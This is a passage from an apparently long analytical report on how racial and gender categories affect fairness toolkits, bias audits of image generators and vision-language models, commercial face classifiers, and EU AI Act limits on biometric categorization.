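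Errors in inferred race can make a measured gap too large as well as too small, so an auditor cannot treat it as a minimum. Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Imperfect Inferences*, tested race inference on Uber users who had reported their own race and agreed to share it. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) summarizes their result as significant errors in the estimated size of racial disparities, some too high and others too low.

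BIRDiE estimates group differences from BISG's probabilities, but it still assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among otherwise similar people of the same race. Married surnames can violate this assumption. Dasanaike found that Asian women with the surname of a partner of another race differ politically from other Asian women. As a result, BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated difference in party registration between Asian men and women. In a national study of turnout, the error instead made the gap between Asian men and women look smaller, and correcting the surnames more than tripled the estimate.

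His simplest correction ignores the surname of any woman who shares it with her partner and uses only her first name and location. This mislabels more individuals, since most couples are the same race and the surname is usually informative. But it removes much of the bias in the group estimates, because the husband's race no longer affects them. The right choice of surnames depends on whether the user wants to label individuals or compare groups, so a package with a single default can't suit both uses.

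### White and non-White in fairness toolkits

A fairness toolkit is a software package for measuring and correcting differences in how a model treats groups. The user supplies data that already include race, so the toolkit doesn't have to guess it. Many toolkits also include functions that load well-known datasets, and these functions can change the race categories in the data.

Adult, the most popular of these datasets, contains records of people who answered a US government survey in March 1994, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In their survey of fairness research up to 2021, Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses of Adult and 81 of COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants. Adult's race field has five values: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. The first four are the races in the 1977 federal standard, which was still in force in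 1994. Hispanic isn't one of the values, so many Hispanic respondents presumably appear as White.

AIF360, a toolkit that IBM developed, reduces the five race values to two when it loads Adult. Its "binary_race" setting, on by default, turns race into "White" (labeled privileged) or "Non-white" (labeled unprivileged). An older interface, in version 0.4.0, likewise stores White as 1 and everyone else as 0. For COMPAS, a setting of the same name keeps only the White and Black defendants, so a programmer who expected it to merge groups as it does for Adult would lose all the Hispanic and Asian defendants.

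Merging everyone who isn't White can hide large differences. Suppose a model approves loans for 50 percent of White applicants, 70 percent of Asian applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants. If there are equally many Asian and Black applicants, the approval rate for "Non-white" is 50 percent, and the toolkit would report no difference between White and non-White applicants.

Using two groups can be useful because some of the original ones are small, many fairness methods were designed to compare only two, and beginners can learn a measure more easily from a simple example. These reasons support offering the option more strongly than making it the default. Unlike DeepFace's merged Asian label, the grouping is easy to undo because the source data still contains the original five values.

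Other toolkits differ. Lale, a machine learning library also from IBM, reduces Adult's race columns to one that records whether someone is White. The loader in version 0.7.0 of Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, has no setting for merging races, so users have to pick the groups themselves. The R package mlr3fairness sets sex as the protected attribute, the one whose groups it compares. Its page on the *Adult Dataset* has a section on known problems with using the data. If one student follows the standard example in AIF360 and another follows the one in mlr3fairness, they could audit the same data but compare different groups, without either having chosen them.

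A warning about a dataset helps only if it reaches the people who use the data. Fabris and colleagues found that many papers used sex as a protected attribute in German Credit, another popular dataset, although nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from it. Some of those papers came out after documentation had shown this. A warning displayed when someone loads the data would probably work better than a separate report.

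### How fairness researchers chose their categories

Abdu and colleagues studied 60 papers from the FAccT conference, part of the research community that writes and uses these toolkits, and found that 36 formally defined race. Twelve of those left the groups for users of the method to specify. Of the 24 that named specific groups, 11 used Black and White, three used White and non-White, two used Black and non-Black, and eight used more than two races.

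Leaving the groups abstract makes a method usable in any country, and a formula for comparing error rates works for any two groups. Hanna and colleagues object that treating groups as interchangeable hides the different kinds of oppression they face. This objection applies less to the formula than to the choice of what to compare. False arrests and language barriers affect some groups much more than others, and someone who sees only "group A" can't tell which to check.

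Abdu and colleagues also recorded how the papers described race. The most common idea was legal protection, in 45 percent of papers, while 28 percent described racial groups as minorities and majorities. Only 10 percent referred to observable differences such as appearance, and about 7 percent to personal identity. Face datasets define race almost entirely by appearance, so a researcher who cites discrimination law as the reason for testing a model with FairFace's labels is combining two ideas of race.

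Some papers used two groups for purely technical reasons. One needed a binary attribute for certain algorithms, so it coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0, as AIF360 does with Adult. Another limited its protected attributes to the percentages of Black and White residents in each community to keep the computation manageable. A third had no demographic data and substituted the first two-valued column it found. Testing on such a column may be enough to show that an algorithm runs, but it can't show that the algorithm is fair to any demographic group.

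Only three of the 24 papers with specific groups disclosed how they handled multiracial people. One labeled them "mixed", another put them under "other" and the third left them out. The choice can affect the results. Suppose a model approves 30 of 100 applicants who are only Black and 30 of 50 who are both Black and White. The approval rate for Black applicants is 30 percent without the second group and 40 percent with it. A company could report whichever figure looked better, and Abdu and colleagues warn that such undisclosed choices leave room for manipulation.

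In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) responded with CIRCSheets, a framework for documenting why developers chose their racial categories and how people were sorted into them. An auditor could learn from a completed sheet whether "White" includes Middle Eastern people, but the sheet can't separate groups that the data have merged. Abdu and colleagues doubt that individual effort is enough and call for institutional changes. For example, a conference could require authors to state who is in each group before it accepts a paper.

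## How the categories shape bias audits of image generators and vision-language models

An image generator turns a short written description, called a prompt, into a picture. If someone asks for "a lawyer", the generator has to draw a person who looks like some race, even though the prompt mentions none. The person in the picture doesn't exist, so there is no self-reported race to compare with. Researchers studying whom a generator tends to draw can only judge how the faces look, and most use a classifier to do this.

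### How the usual audit works

In the usual automated audit, researchers write prompts that mention no race or gender, then generate many images from each prompt. A classifier labels every face, and the researchers compare each group's share of the faces with a target.

Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed bias audits of image generators and found two common targets for the mix of people in the images: an equal share for every group, or the makeup of a real population, such as the people who work in an occupation. They criticize automated audits for adopting equal shares without a good justification. Few of the audits set a limit beyond which a generator fails.

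A common measure of the gap is the total variation distance. If *p*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the generated faces and *q*ᵢ is its target share, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

It equals the share of faces that would have to switch groups for the generator to match the target, so it is 0 when all the shares already match.

### One set of images, several scores

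Suppose a generator draws 40 percent White faces and 10 percent from each of FairFace's six other groups. An even target would give each group 14.3 percent. White faces are 25.7 points over and each of the other groups is 4.3 points under, so the distance from the target is 0.257. The table shows the results if the auditor uses a shorter list of groups.

| Treatment of the seven groups | Resulting shares | Even target | Distance |
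|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all seven | 40% White, 10% for each other group | 14.3% | 0.257 |
| Merge White, Middle Eastern and Latino; merge the two Asian groups | 60%, 20% Asian, 10% Black, 10% Indian | 25% | 0.35 |
| Drop Middle Eastern and Latino faces; merge the two Asian groups | 50% White, 25% Asian, 12.5% Black, 12.5% Indian | 25% | 0.25 |
| Use UTKFace's five groups | 40% White, 20% Asian, 20% Others, 10% Black, 10% Indian | 20% | 0.20 |

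The images are the same in every row, but an auditor could report a distance of either 0.20 or 0.35 and call the target "equal representation" in both cases.

Merging groups can't raise the distance if the auditor merges their targets too. White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces would have a combined target of three-sevenths, or 43 percent, and the distance would fall from 0.257 to 0.171 because the surplus of White faces partly cancels the shortage of the other two. The distance rises to 0.35 only because the auditor resets the target to a quarter for each new group, which lowers the combined target for these three from 43 percent to 25 percent.

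Dropping groups has a different effect because it also removes their faces from the total. With only 80 of every 100 faces left, the White share rises from 40 to 50 percent, even though the generator produces no more White faces.

A short list of groups can even reverse the ranking of two generators. A second generator might draw equal numbers of White, Black, Indian and Asian faces and never draw anyone Middle Eastern or Latino. It would get a perfect score of 0 in an audit that drops those two groups. If half its Asian faces are East Asian and half Southeast Asian, its distance with all seven groups is 0.32, which is worse than that of the generator in the table.

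Smith and colleagues would like more audits to set pass-or-fail limits. With a limit of 0.3, the generator in the table would pass on three of the four lists and fail on the other, so the rule has to specify the categories as well as the limit.

### Which groups auditors merge or leave out

Auditors often start from FairFace's seven groups and then shorten the list. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), an audit of the generator SDXL, used a classifier trained on FairFace but merged the two Asian groups. The paper explains that researchers widely study these classes "due to their availability from FairFace", a reason unrelated to which groups a generator might misrepresent.

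Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, reduced the seven groups to three (Black, white, and neither) to make the judgment less ambiguous. They also gave their annotators a "Cannot Determine" option.

For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested FairFace's classifier before choosing their groups. It did much worse on Indian and Latino faces than on the rest, so they combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one group, "Others". They also asked 19 people to label faces. These raters recognized White, Black and Asian faces 89 to 97 percent of the time but often confused the three merged groups with each other, so a better classifier might not have helped much.

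Wei and colleagues compared neutral prompts with prompts for happy, sad, angry or surprised people to see whether naming an emotion changes who appears. The share of "Others" fell by 9.9 percentage points for surprised people and rose by 4.7 for angry ones. They decline to interpret these changes because "Others" combines three groups and they can't tell which of the three changed.

A shorter list can also affect how developers train a generator. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a generator for producing more diverse output, as measured with five race classes and two genders. It doesn't measure Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial people, and explains that this "follows prior" fairness work on image generators. Earlier auditors used short lists for practical reasons, but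 here the list helps determine which faces the generator learns to draw. The race reward has no Middle Eastern class, so it doesn't specifically encourage the generator to draw Middle Eastern faces.

Leaving out a group that the classifier can't recognize keeps those errors out of the audit's result. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's tests on new photographs, FairFace's model matched the workers' label for only about a quarter of Latino faces. If it did equally badly on generated images, a generator that drew all seven groups in equal numbers would still appear to underrepresent Latinos. Its measured distance would be about 0.11 even if the classifier made no mistakes about the other groups. An auditor therefore has to choose between including Latinos, which adds classifier error to the measurement, and leaving them out.

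### Debiasing pictures of several people

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) presents a method for varying the race and gender of people within a single picture. Some earlier methods push everyone in a picture toward the same group, so the totals over many pictures may look balanced even though, for example, all four nurses in any one picture appear to belong to the same group. The new method locates each person as the picture is generated and steers each one separately toward a randomly chosen race and gender.

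They tested it with 30 occupations on two generators, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, making 4,500 images per method on each. They measured racial balance with the deviation ratio, which is the largest gap between any group's share and an equal share, divided by the largest possible gap. On FLUX, the ratio fell from 0.748 to 0.299. The starting value means one group made up about 81 percent of the faces counted.

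All the paper's race and gender figures depend on FairFace's classifier. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön keep four groups (White, Black, Asian and Indian) and drop Middle Eastern and Latino because earlier studies had found them too easily confused with other categories. For the invented generator in the table, dropping those two from the full seven groups raises the deviation ratio from 0.30 to 0.33 but lowers the total variation distance from 0.257 to 0.25. Whether dropping the groups makes a generator look better or worse therefore depends on the measure.

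Unlike many auditors, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön checked their classifier on generated images. They asked both generators for groups of people who all fit one description, such as three Black women, and kept the images that showed the right number of faces. That gave them 1,832 faces.

| Classifier | Race matched the prompt | Answered with a dropped category |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% |
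| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% |

CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, never returned "Middle Eastern" or "Latino" because the researchers gave it only the four groups as options. The paper doesn't make clear whether the outputs in the last column count as errors. If they do, they account for more than half of the errors by FairFace and DeepFace.

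The labels that the paper calls "known" are just the words in the prompt, and no person looked at the faces to assign them. A high score may show only that the generator and the classifier associate the same features with each group. If both learned from web images in which "Indian woman" usually goes with the same few features, the generator will produce those features and the classifier will recognize them. The test would then reveal little about how well the classifier works on Indian women who look different. The score could also understate the classifier's accuracy, because when a generated face doesn't match the prompt, a correct classification counts as an error.

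FairFace's model did much worse on real people. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's tests, it matched the workers' label for 81.5 percent of Black faces and 61.1 percent of Indian faces. Those tests were harder because they used ordinary photographs and had seven possible answers, and some of the workers' labels were probably wrong. Still, the difference suggests that generated faces are unusually easy to classify. Annotators also agreed unusually often about the computer-generated faces in *SynPAIN*.

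Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found that the three classifiers agreed closely, scoring 0.94 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. They describe the classifiers as separately built, but the classifiers are less independent than that suggests, because DeepFace's race model was trained on FairFace's labels and both generators process prompts partly with CLIP's text encoder, which turns words into numbers.

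A small study with human raters gives better evidence that the method works. In 65 sessions, people compared pairs of images and chose the one whose people looked more diverse. They chose the new method's image over the unsteered generator's in 88.5 percent of judgments. The raters didn't have to name a race, so the classifier's categories couldn't affect their answers. But they also didn't record which groups they saw. If the method steers images only toward the four races it counts, as seems likely, it does nothing to add Latino or Middle Eastern faces.

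### When the label set is part of a prompt

Some auditors have replaced dedicated race classifiers with vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text. They ask the model what race the person in an image appears to be. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash this way. The prompt required the model to choose "EXACTLY ONE category" from White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other.

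When an audit uses a vision-language model such as Gemini to classify faces, the prompt lists the categories. Adding a category to DeepFace means finding labeled faces and retraining the model, whereas Mucher and colleagues could have added "Middle Eastern" by typing two words. This makes a bad list much easier to fix. It also makes it easier for lists to vary without anyone noticing, because two audits that both used Gemini may have given it different choices. The prompt doesn't define the categories, so whether "Asian" includes Indians depends on what Gemini learned from training data that outside auditors can't inspect.

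To test the labels, two members of the team classified 300 of the images. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between the people and Gemini, but it was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category. When raters disagreed about a Hispanic label, the other label was White in 59 percent of cases and Asian in 33 percent. When the humans and Gemini split between White and Hispanic, Gemini was more likely to choose Hispanic. Using a newer and much more capable model evidently hasn't solved the problem that FairFace's workers had classifying Latino faces.

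The audit used 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname, such as "a person from Baltimore". Three generators produced 100 images for each prompt. The target was the matching racial breakdown from census data, and the average distance from it was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The raters disagreed too often for the difference between the first two scores to be meaningful. Stable Diffusion's images were clearly further from the US figures, but Mucher and colleagues point out that they would fit the world population better because they included many more Asian faces.

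Comparing generated faces with a census also mixes two kinds of race data. Census shares come from people's own answers, while Gemini classifies faces by appearance. Suppose a town is 60 percent White and 40 percent Hispanic, and a quarter of its Hispanic residents look White to most observers. A generator that matched the town perfectly would appear to produce 70 percent White and 30 percent Hispanic people, a distance of 0.10 from the target. A similar mismatch arises for Middle Eastern people, because the census data count most of them as White but Gemini can label them "Other".

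Researchers still use the older label files to measure the accuracy of prompted models. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and several others on faces from FairFace and UTKFace. The model they fine-tuned on FairFace reached 81.1 percent accuracy for race. A model that classified Latino faces more sensibly than FairFace's workers did would lose points on this kind of test, because its answers would differ from their labels.

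Category names can also become ambiguous when they are used in prompts. "White" is only a race label in FairFace's files, but in a prompt it can also mean a color. In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (2025) tried to generate pictures of people in FairFace's "white" category. Stable Diffusion 3 produced people with white paint on their faces, so the researchers switched to "caucasian". When they searched a set of generated images for "a black person", CLIP's best match was a dark silhouette.

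### FairFace as a test for CLIP

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It can sort images into any categories a user writes down, without further training, and it became a component of many later systems. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, used FairFace as "an initial bias probe" and found that CLIP classified gender with over 95 percent accuracy in every race category.

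A further test was much less reassuring. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP classify 10,000 FairFace images. It could choose from 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

| FairFace race label | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
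|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave Black faces non-human labels nearly twice as often as faces from any other group. It gave Middle Eastern faces crime-related labels almost twice as often as Latino faces, a difference that would not have appeared under UTKFace's categories, which put both groups in "Others".

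Agarwal and colleagues also added the label "child" to the list of choices, because the model had often given young people crime-related or non-human labels. The share of people aged 10 to 19 who received one of those labels fell from 29.5 to 14.7 percent, while the share for people in their thirties barely changed. The model and the photographs were the same, so the harm that an audit measures can depend on which harmless labels the auditor offers.

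The same thing may have affected the race results. A face got a crime-related label only if that label fit better than all 14 combinations of race and gender. Web captions seldom mention that someone is White, so "White man" may have scored as a poor match for many White men, and CLIP may have given them another label instead. This is only a guess, but it would help explain why White faces had the highest rate of crime-related labels. An auditor could test it by replacing the race labels with the single word "person".

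Later studies have relied on FairFace to check newer models. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* ranked FairFace's images by how well they matched prompts such as "Photo of a surgeon", then counted how many of the top 100 had each race label. It treated a one-seventh share for each race as perfect balance. Averaged over four models from the CLIP and OpenCLIP families, 32.5 percent of the top images for "surgeon" were labeled Indian.

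FairFace isn't exactly balanced. AlDahoul and colleagues report that its training images include 16,527 White faces and only 9,216 Middle Eastern ones. A random sample would be about 19 percent White and 11 percent Middle Eastern, a distance of 0.06 from an even split. This imbalance can't explain the Indian surgeons, but it could explain some of the milder skews.

The main finding also depends on the list of categories. If Indians count as Asian, as they do in TimmaJ's four groups, 57.5 percent of the surgeons are Asian and Indians no longer appear as a separate group. The study acknowledges that FairFace's definitions may not fit healthcare around the world.

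Eschner and colleagues used FairFace to test CLIP itself for bias. They picked a sample in which the men were evenly divided between the "latino" and "white" labels. CLIP still rated "male" as slightly closer to the White faces, which they took as a sign of bias. They may be right, but the comparison assumes that the faces labeled Latino form a separate group, and people and models apply that label least consistently.

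### How much coarse groups can reveal

The auditors' best defense is that the skews they find are too large for imperfect categories to explain. Wei and colleagues generated 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese models. Given neutral prompts, three of the eight models each produced more than 80 percent White faces, while the researchers estimated that White people make up about 11 percent of the world population. Even without the most skewed model, the distances for race ranged from 0.23 to 0.74.

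Simple arithmetic supports them. A classifier's mistakes can change the distance by no more than the share of faces it mislabels. FairFace's model classified race correctly in 90 percent of the portraits in a standard research collection. If it does equally well on generated faces, a measured distance of 0.74 means a true distance of at least 0.64. The lowest measured distance, 0.23, is less secure because the true distance could be as low as 0.13.

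Human labels support the same conclusion. *EquiSteer* (2026), a paper on another debiasing method, reports a test in which people sorted 50 images from each of two generators into five racial groups. They labeled 68 and 66 percent of the faces White before the correction and 16 and 15 percent afterward. The samples are small, but the drop is far too large to be chance, and the count didn't use a race classifier.

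Mucher and colleagues found an even clearer case. Gemini labeled only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 images Black, about 1 percent, although the researchers had deliberately included places, surnames and occupations with large Black shares. If Gemini had missed half of the Black faces, the true figure would still be about 2 percent. A shortfall this large is evident without a seven-group list or an exact definition of "Black".

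Coarse groups also make it easier to study combinations. Wei and colleagues crossed four races with two genders and three age bands, giving 24 cells for 1,000 neutral images per model. Seven races would have given 42 cells, many nearly empty. Four of the eight models generated no young Black women. Of the people in FLUX's images, 36 percent were women and 8.8 percent were Black, but only 1.9 percent were young Black women, below the roughly 2.5 percent expected if race, gender and age were unrelated.

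The size of a skew still depends on the population the images are compared with. No worldwide count by race exists, so Wei and colleagues assigned most countries' entire populations to one group, with Latin America in "Others". A Brazilian who calls herself *branca* (white) is therefore counted in "Others", while a generated face that looks just like hers may count as White. When they compared the Western models with the populations of the United States and Europe instead, the surplus of White faces shrank, and some models came fairly close to the population shares.

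The defense is weakest for generators that developers have already corrected. When a distance has fallen to 0.05, classifier errors could account for all of it or could hide a larger distance. A group that isn't on the list could also be completely absent from the images. A claim that a generator is now balanced therefore needs a longer list and better labels than a claim that it draws too many White people. Auditors who use FairFace's seven-race classifier could at least report the results for all seven groups next to those for their shorter list, since the classifier has already produced the scores.

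## Decisions about people and the limits set by companies and law

When a classifier mislabels a person, the harm depends on what decision someone makes using the label. Most documented uses of race and gender classifiers produce only aggregate statistics, such as the share of women in news photographs. Others are used to check whether a company treats groups differently, and a few to flag individuals to the police.

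No publicly documented case links DeepFace, FairFace's models or wru to a decision about a particular person. There may be undocumented cases, because anyone can run these tools privately and a rejected tenant would rarely find out what software the landlord had used.

### Counts for research and marketing

Social scientists have used face datasets to study who appears in books and the news. In *What We Teach About Race and Gender* (2023), Adukia, Eble and colleagues trained a classifier on UTKFace and ran it on a century of award-winning American children's books. They also measured skin color directly, and found that the most influential books showed lighter-skinned characters than other books did. UTKFace's race codes have little effect on that finding, but they would affect a count of Latino characters because the dataset puts Latinos in "Others".

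The Pew Research Center built its own two-gender classifier for photographs that 17 American news outlets posted on Facebook in 2018. The classifier labeled 33 percent of the people in them as women. If it had mislabeled one man in ten and one woman in ten, the true share would have been about 29 percent, and men would still have outnumbered women.

The best-documented marketing case also involves gender. In 2020, Canadian privacy regulators found that Cadillac Fairview, a shopping mall operator, had hidden cameras in information kiosks at 12 malls and used software to estimate visitors' age and gender. The evidence for race labels in marketing is weaker. Clarifai sold them and TimmaJ tested them on advertisements, but Clarifai's product announcement doesn't show how customers used them.

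### Checks for discrimination

Airbnb uses guests' perceived race to measure whether its hosts discriminate, which is the right measure for this purpose. An outside partner assigns guests a race based on their names and profile photographs. In 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4 percent of their booking attempts, compared with 94.1 percent for guests perceived as White.

The clearest case of inferred race affecting individuals comes from car loans. In 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department accused the lender Ally of letting dealers charge Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers more than White ones. Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, so the agencies used BISG to estimate it from surnames and addresses. Ally agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers.

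The government then had to decide who would get the money. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2015 that borrowers with at least a 95 percent estimated chance of belonging to one of the groups would receive a check unless they opted out. Those between 50 and 95 percent had to confirm that they qualified. BISG was a reasonable way to estimate the size of the gap but a much worse way to identify the people who had overpaid, because its errors with shared and married surnames meant that an overcharged borrower could miss out on a check, or someone with no claim could receive one.

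Meta's use of BISG was closer to estimating group totals. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, the company estimated the racial makeup of the audience for each housing advertisement and adjusted delivery if that makeup differed too much from that of the eligible users. In 2024, LinkedIn researchers described a similar approach in hiring that combines BISG with some members' own answers about their race to measure bias in the site's products.

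These uses are well documented because regulators or the companies themselves published them. None of them relied on a face classifier.

### Police and state surveillance

The strongest evidence that a state uses faces to single out an ethnic group comes from China. In April 2019, the *New York Times* reported that police in several Chinese cities were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the Xinjiang region. In one month, the police system in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia checked 500,000 times whether residents were Uyghurs. CloudWalk, a face recognition company, advertised a system that would send an alarm if the number of Uyghurs in a neighborhood rose from one to six within 20 days.

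In 2020 IPVM, a publication that covers surveillance equipment, found a test report by Huawei and Megvii, the company behind Face++. A "Uyghur alarm" was among the functions that had passed the test. Huawei said this was only a test. IPVM also found that Alibaba's cloud business had shown customers how to detect Uyghur faces, and Alibaba then said it had removed the feature.

These reports are good evidence that companies built such systems and that some police forces ran them. They provide much less evidence of how accurate the systems were, and they don't link any particular arrest to an ethnicity label.

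The Chinese systems did not need FairFace's list, which has no Uyghur category. Chinese identity cards record the holder's ethnicity, so the authorities already have photographs labelled by ethnicity. They can also look up the ethnicity of anyone they have identified, so a face classifier is most useful for flagging people they have not identified. Although a longer list of groups helps an audit, a group under surveillance may be safer if classifiers have no category for it.

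American police have had access to similar tools. *The Intercept* reported in 2018 that IBM had used New York police footage to develop software for searching video by skin color and had later sold a product with the tags "Asian", "Black" and "White". The New York police said they had tested the software but never used skin color searches in their surveillance system.

Most police face recognition instead compares a photograph with a database of known people and needs no race label. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his driver's license photograph to a shoplifter on security video. Race categories matter for this software mainly when someone tests it. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition on police mugshots and found that, among algorithms developed in the United States, false matches were most common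 for American Indians. A test with FairFace's seven categories could not have found this, because none of them is for American Indians.

### Gender labels and self-reported gender

For a long time, researchers scored gender classifiers against an observer's opinion. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker used people's own descriptions instead. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, and ran them through four commercial classifiers.

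| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. The services scored zero on all 1,050 photographs with these hashtags, which the researchers could work out without running the test because no service had a correct label for them. More training data could raise the score for trans men but not this score.

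Many trans men also use #man, so the first two rows don't include only cisgender people (those whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth). The researchers also left out blurry, filtered and partly hidden faces, so ordinary snapshots would probably have produced more errors.

A later audit, *Face the Facts* (Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, 2024), included DeepFace among the four systems it tested between December 2022 and May 2023. It used 1,492 portraits from seven psychology databases in which people had reported their own gender and race. Amazon's Rekognition got the gender right for 98.4 percent of faces, Kairos for 96.3, Face++ for 93.2 and DeepFace for 72.5. All four did worst on Black women. Kairos mislabeled 16 of 180, or about 9 percent, while DeepFace labeled 20.2 percent of Black women correctly, far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

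The much higher figure in DeepFace's documentation, 97.44 percent, can still be right because it was measured on different photographs. Serengil trained and tested the gender model on pictures of well-known people from Wikipedia, whereas the psychology portraits show ordinary people with neutral expressions. DeepFace correctly classified roughly 99 percent of the men and 51 percent of the women, as calculated from the audit's published totals and test statistics. Its main error was therefore classifying women as men, which it did to Black women about four times in five. A company that relied on the documentation would not have known about this error.

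The audit used self-reported labels, which made it a better test than one using observers' guesses, but the labels covered few categories. The seven databases recorded only women and men, so the audit couldn't measure errors for anyone else. It had five racial groups (Asian, Black, Latinx, White and Multiracial), so it had no result for Middle Eastern women.

Owens and colleagues also studied how people react to such errors. They presented the same Kairos results for Black faces in two forms, a table of numbers and composite portraits that blended the faces the system had got right or wrong. In a mostly White sample, the form made no clear difference to how biased participants thought the system was. Black participants rated it as more biased when they saw the portraits, and were less willing to accept its use in airport security.

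### What companies have withdrawn

Several large vendors have stopped offering gender labels. In 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business, and Google removed "man" and "woman" from the labels its image service could return. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender, age and emotion outputs of its face service. Owens and colleagues could not include Microsoft's and IBM's gender models in their audit, as earlier audits had, because the models were no longer public.

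Amazon kept its gender output but advises customers not to use it for decisions that affect a person's rights or access to services. The advice is sensible, but the service returns the same label however customers use it. There was less to withdraw for race, because Amazon's and Microsoft's face services had not returned it, although smaller companies such as Clarifai had.

Removing a gender field doesn't always stop a service from labelling people by gender. Google's service already had no gender classifier in 2019, so Scheuerman and colleagues left it out of their accuracy test. But they also examined the general labels that such services attach to pictures, such as "hair" or "dress", and found that Google labelled a trans man with long hair and red lipstick "lady", with a score of 0.864.

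General-purpose AI models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because their answers are not limited to a fixed set of labels. OpenAI's 2023 safety document for GPT-4V, its first widely released model that accepted images, describes testing how well early versions recognized race, gender and age, partly on FairFace. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse most such requests. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibits customers from using its models to infer characteristics such as race from biometric data.

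Refusals have been uneven. AlDahoul and colleagues got race labels from GPT-4o for FairFace's photographs in 2024, and Mucher and colleagues had Gemini label thousands of generated faces. A blanket refusal would have blocked both of these research projects along with a landlord screening tenants. Because the model receives the same kind of request in each case, often with no reliable information about who is asking or why, a rule about purposes is easier to write into a contract than to train into a model.

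### The European ban

The EU's AI Act bans systems that categorize individual people by their biometric data to infer their race. Biometric data means measurable features of the body or behavior, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The ban also covers inferences about political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life and sexual orientation. It took effect on 2 February 2025 (Dallmeier, *New EU guidelines on prohibited AI practices under the EU AI Act*, 2025). Violations can cost a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

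The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, break the ban into five conditions, all of which must hold:

- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system;
- the system sorts people into categories;
- it sorts them individually;
- it does so from their biometric data;
- it aims to infer one of the listed characteristics.

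The ban covers a program that claims to detect race from a voice, but not one that sorts people by skin color. The Commission's distinction fits Kärkkäinen and Joo's earlier argument that skin color is a poor stand-in for race. It also leaves a gap, because a nightclub could turn away everyone with skin darker than a certain shade without labeling anyone by race. This ban would not apply to the nightclub, though discrimination law still would.

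Software that estimates the ethnicity of passers-by to produce a count is a harder case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats it as categorizing a group, which would put it outside the ban, but the European Commission lists it as an example of individual categorization. The Commission's reading makes more technical sense, because a classifier such as FairFace's labels one face at a time and the count is a sum of those labels.

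The ban has an exception for labeling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets. The Commission explains that developers may need labels to make sure a dataset represents all groups equally, which was the purpose of FairFace. The same model could therefore be legal when a developer uses it to balance a set of training photographs but illegal when a shop uses it on customers.

The Act's wording also exempts "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Commission gives the example of investigators sorting abuse images by features such as hair color and scars. It also points to a separate EU law that prohibits police profiling if it results in discrimination by race or ethnic origin. An alarm triggered by members of one ethnic group, as in the Chinese systems, would be very hard to defend under that law even if the AI Act's exemption covered it.

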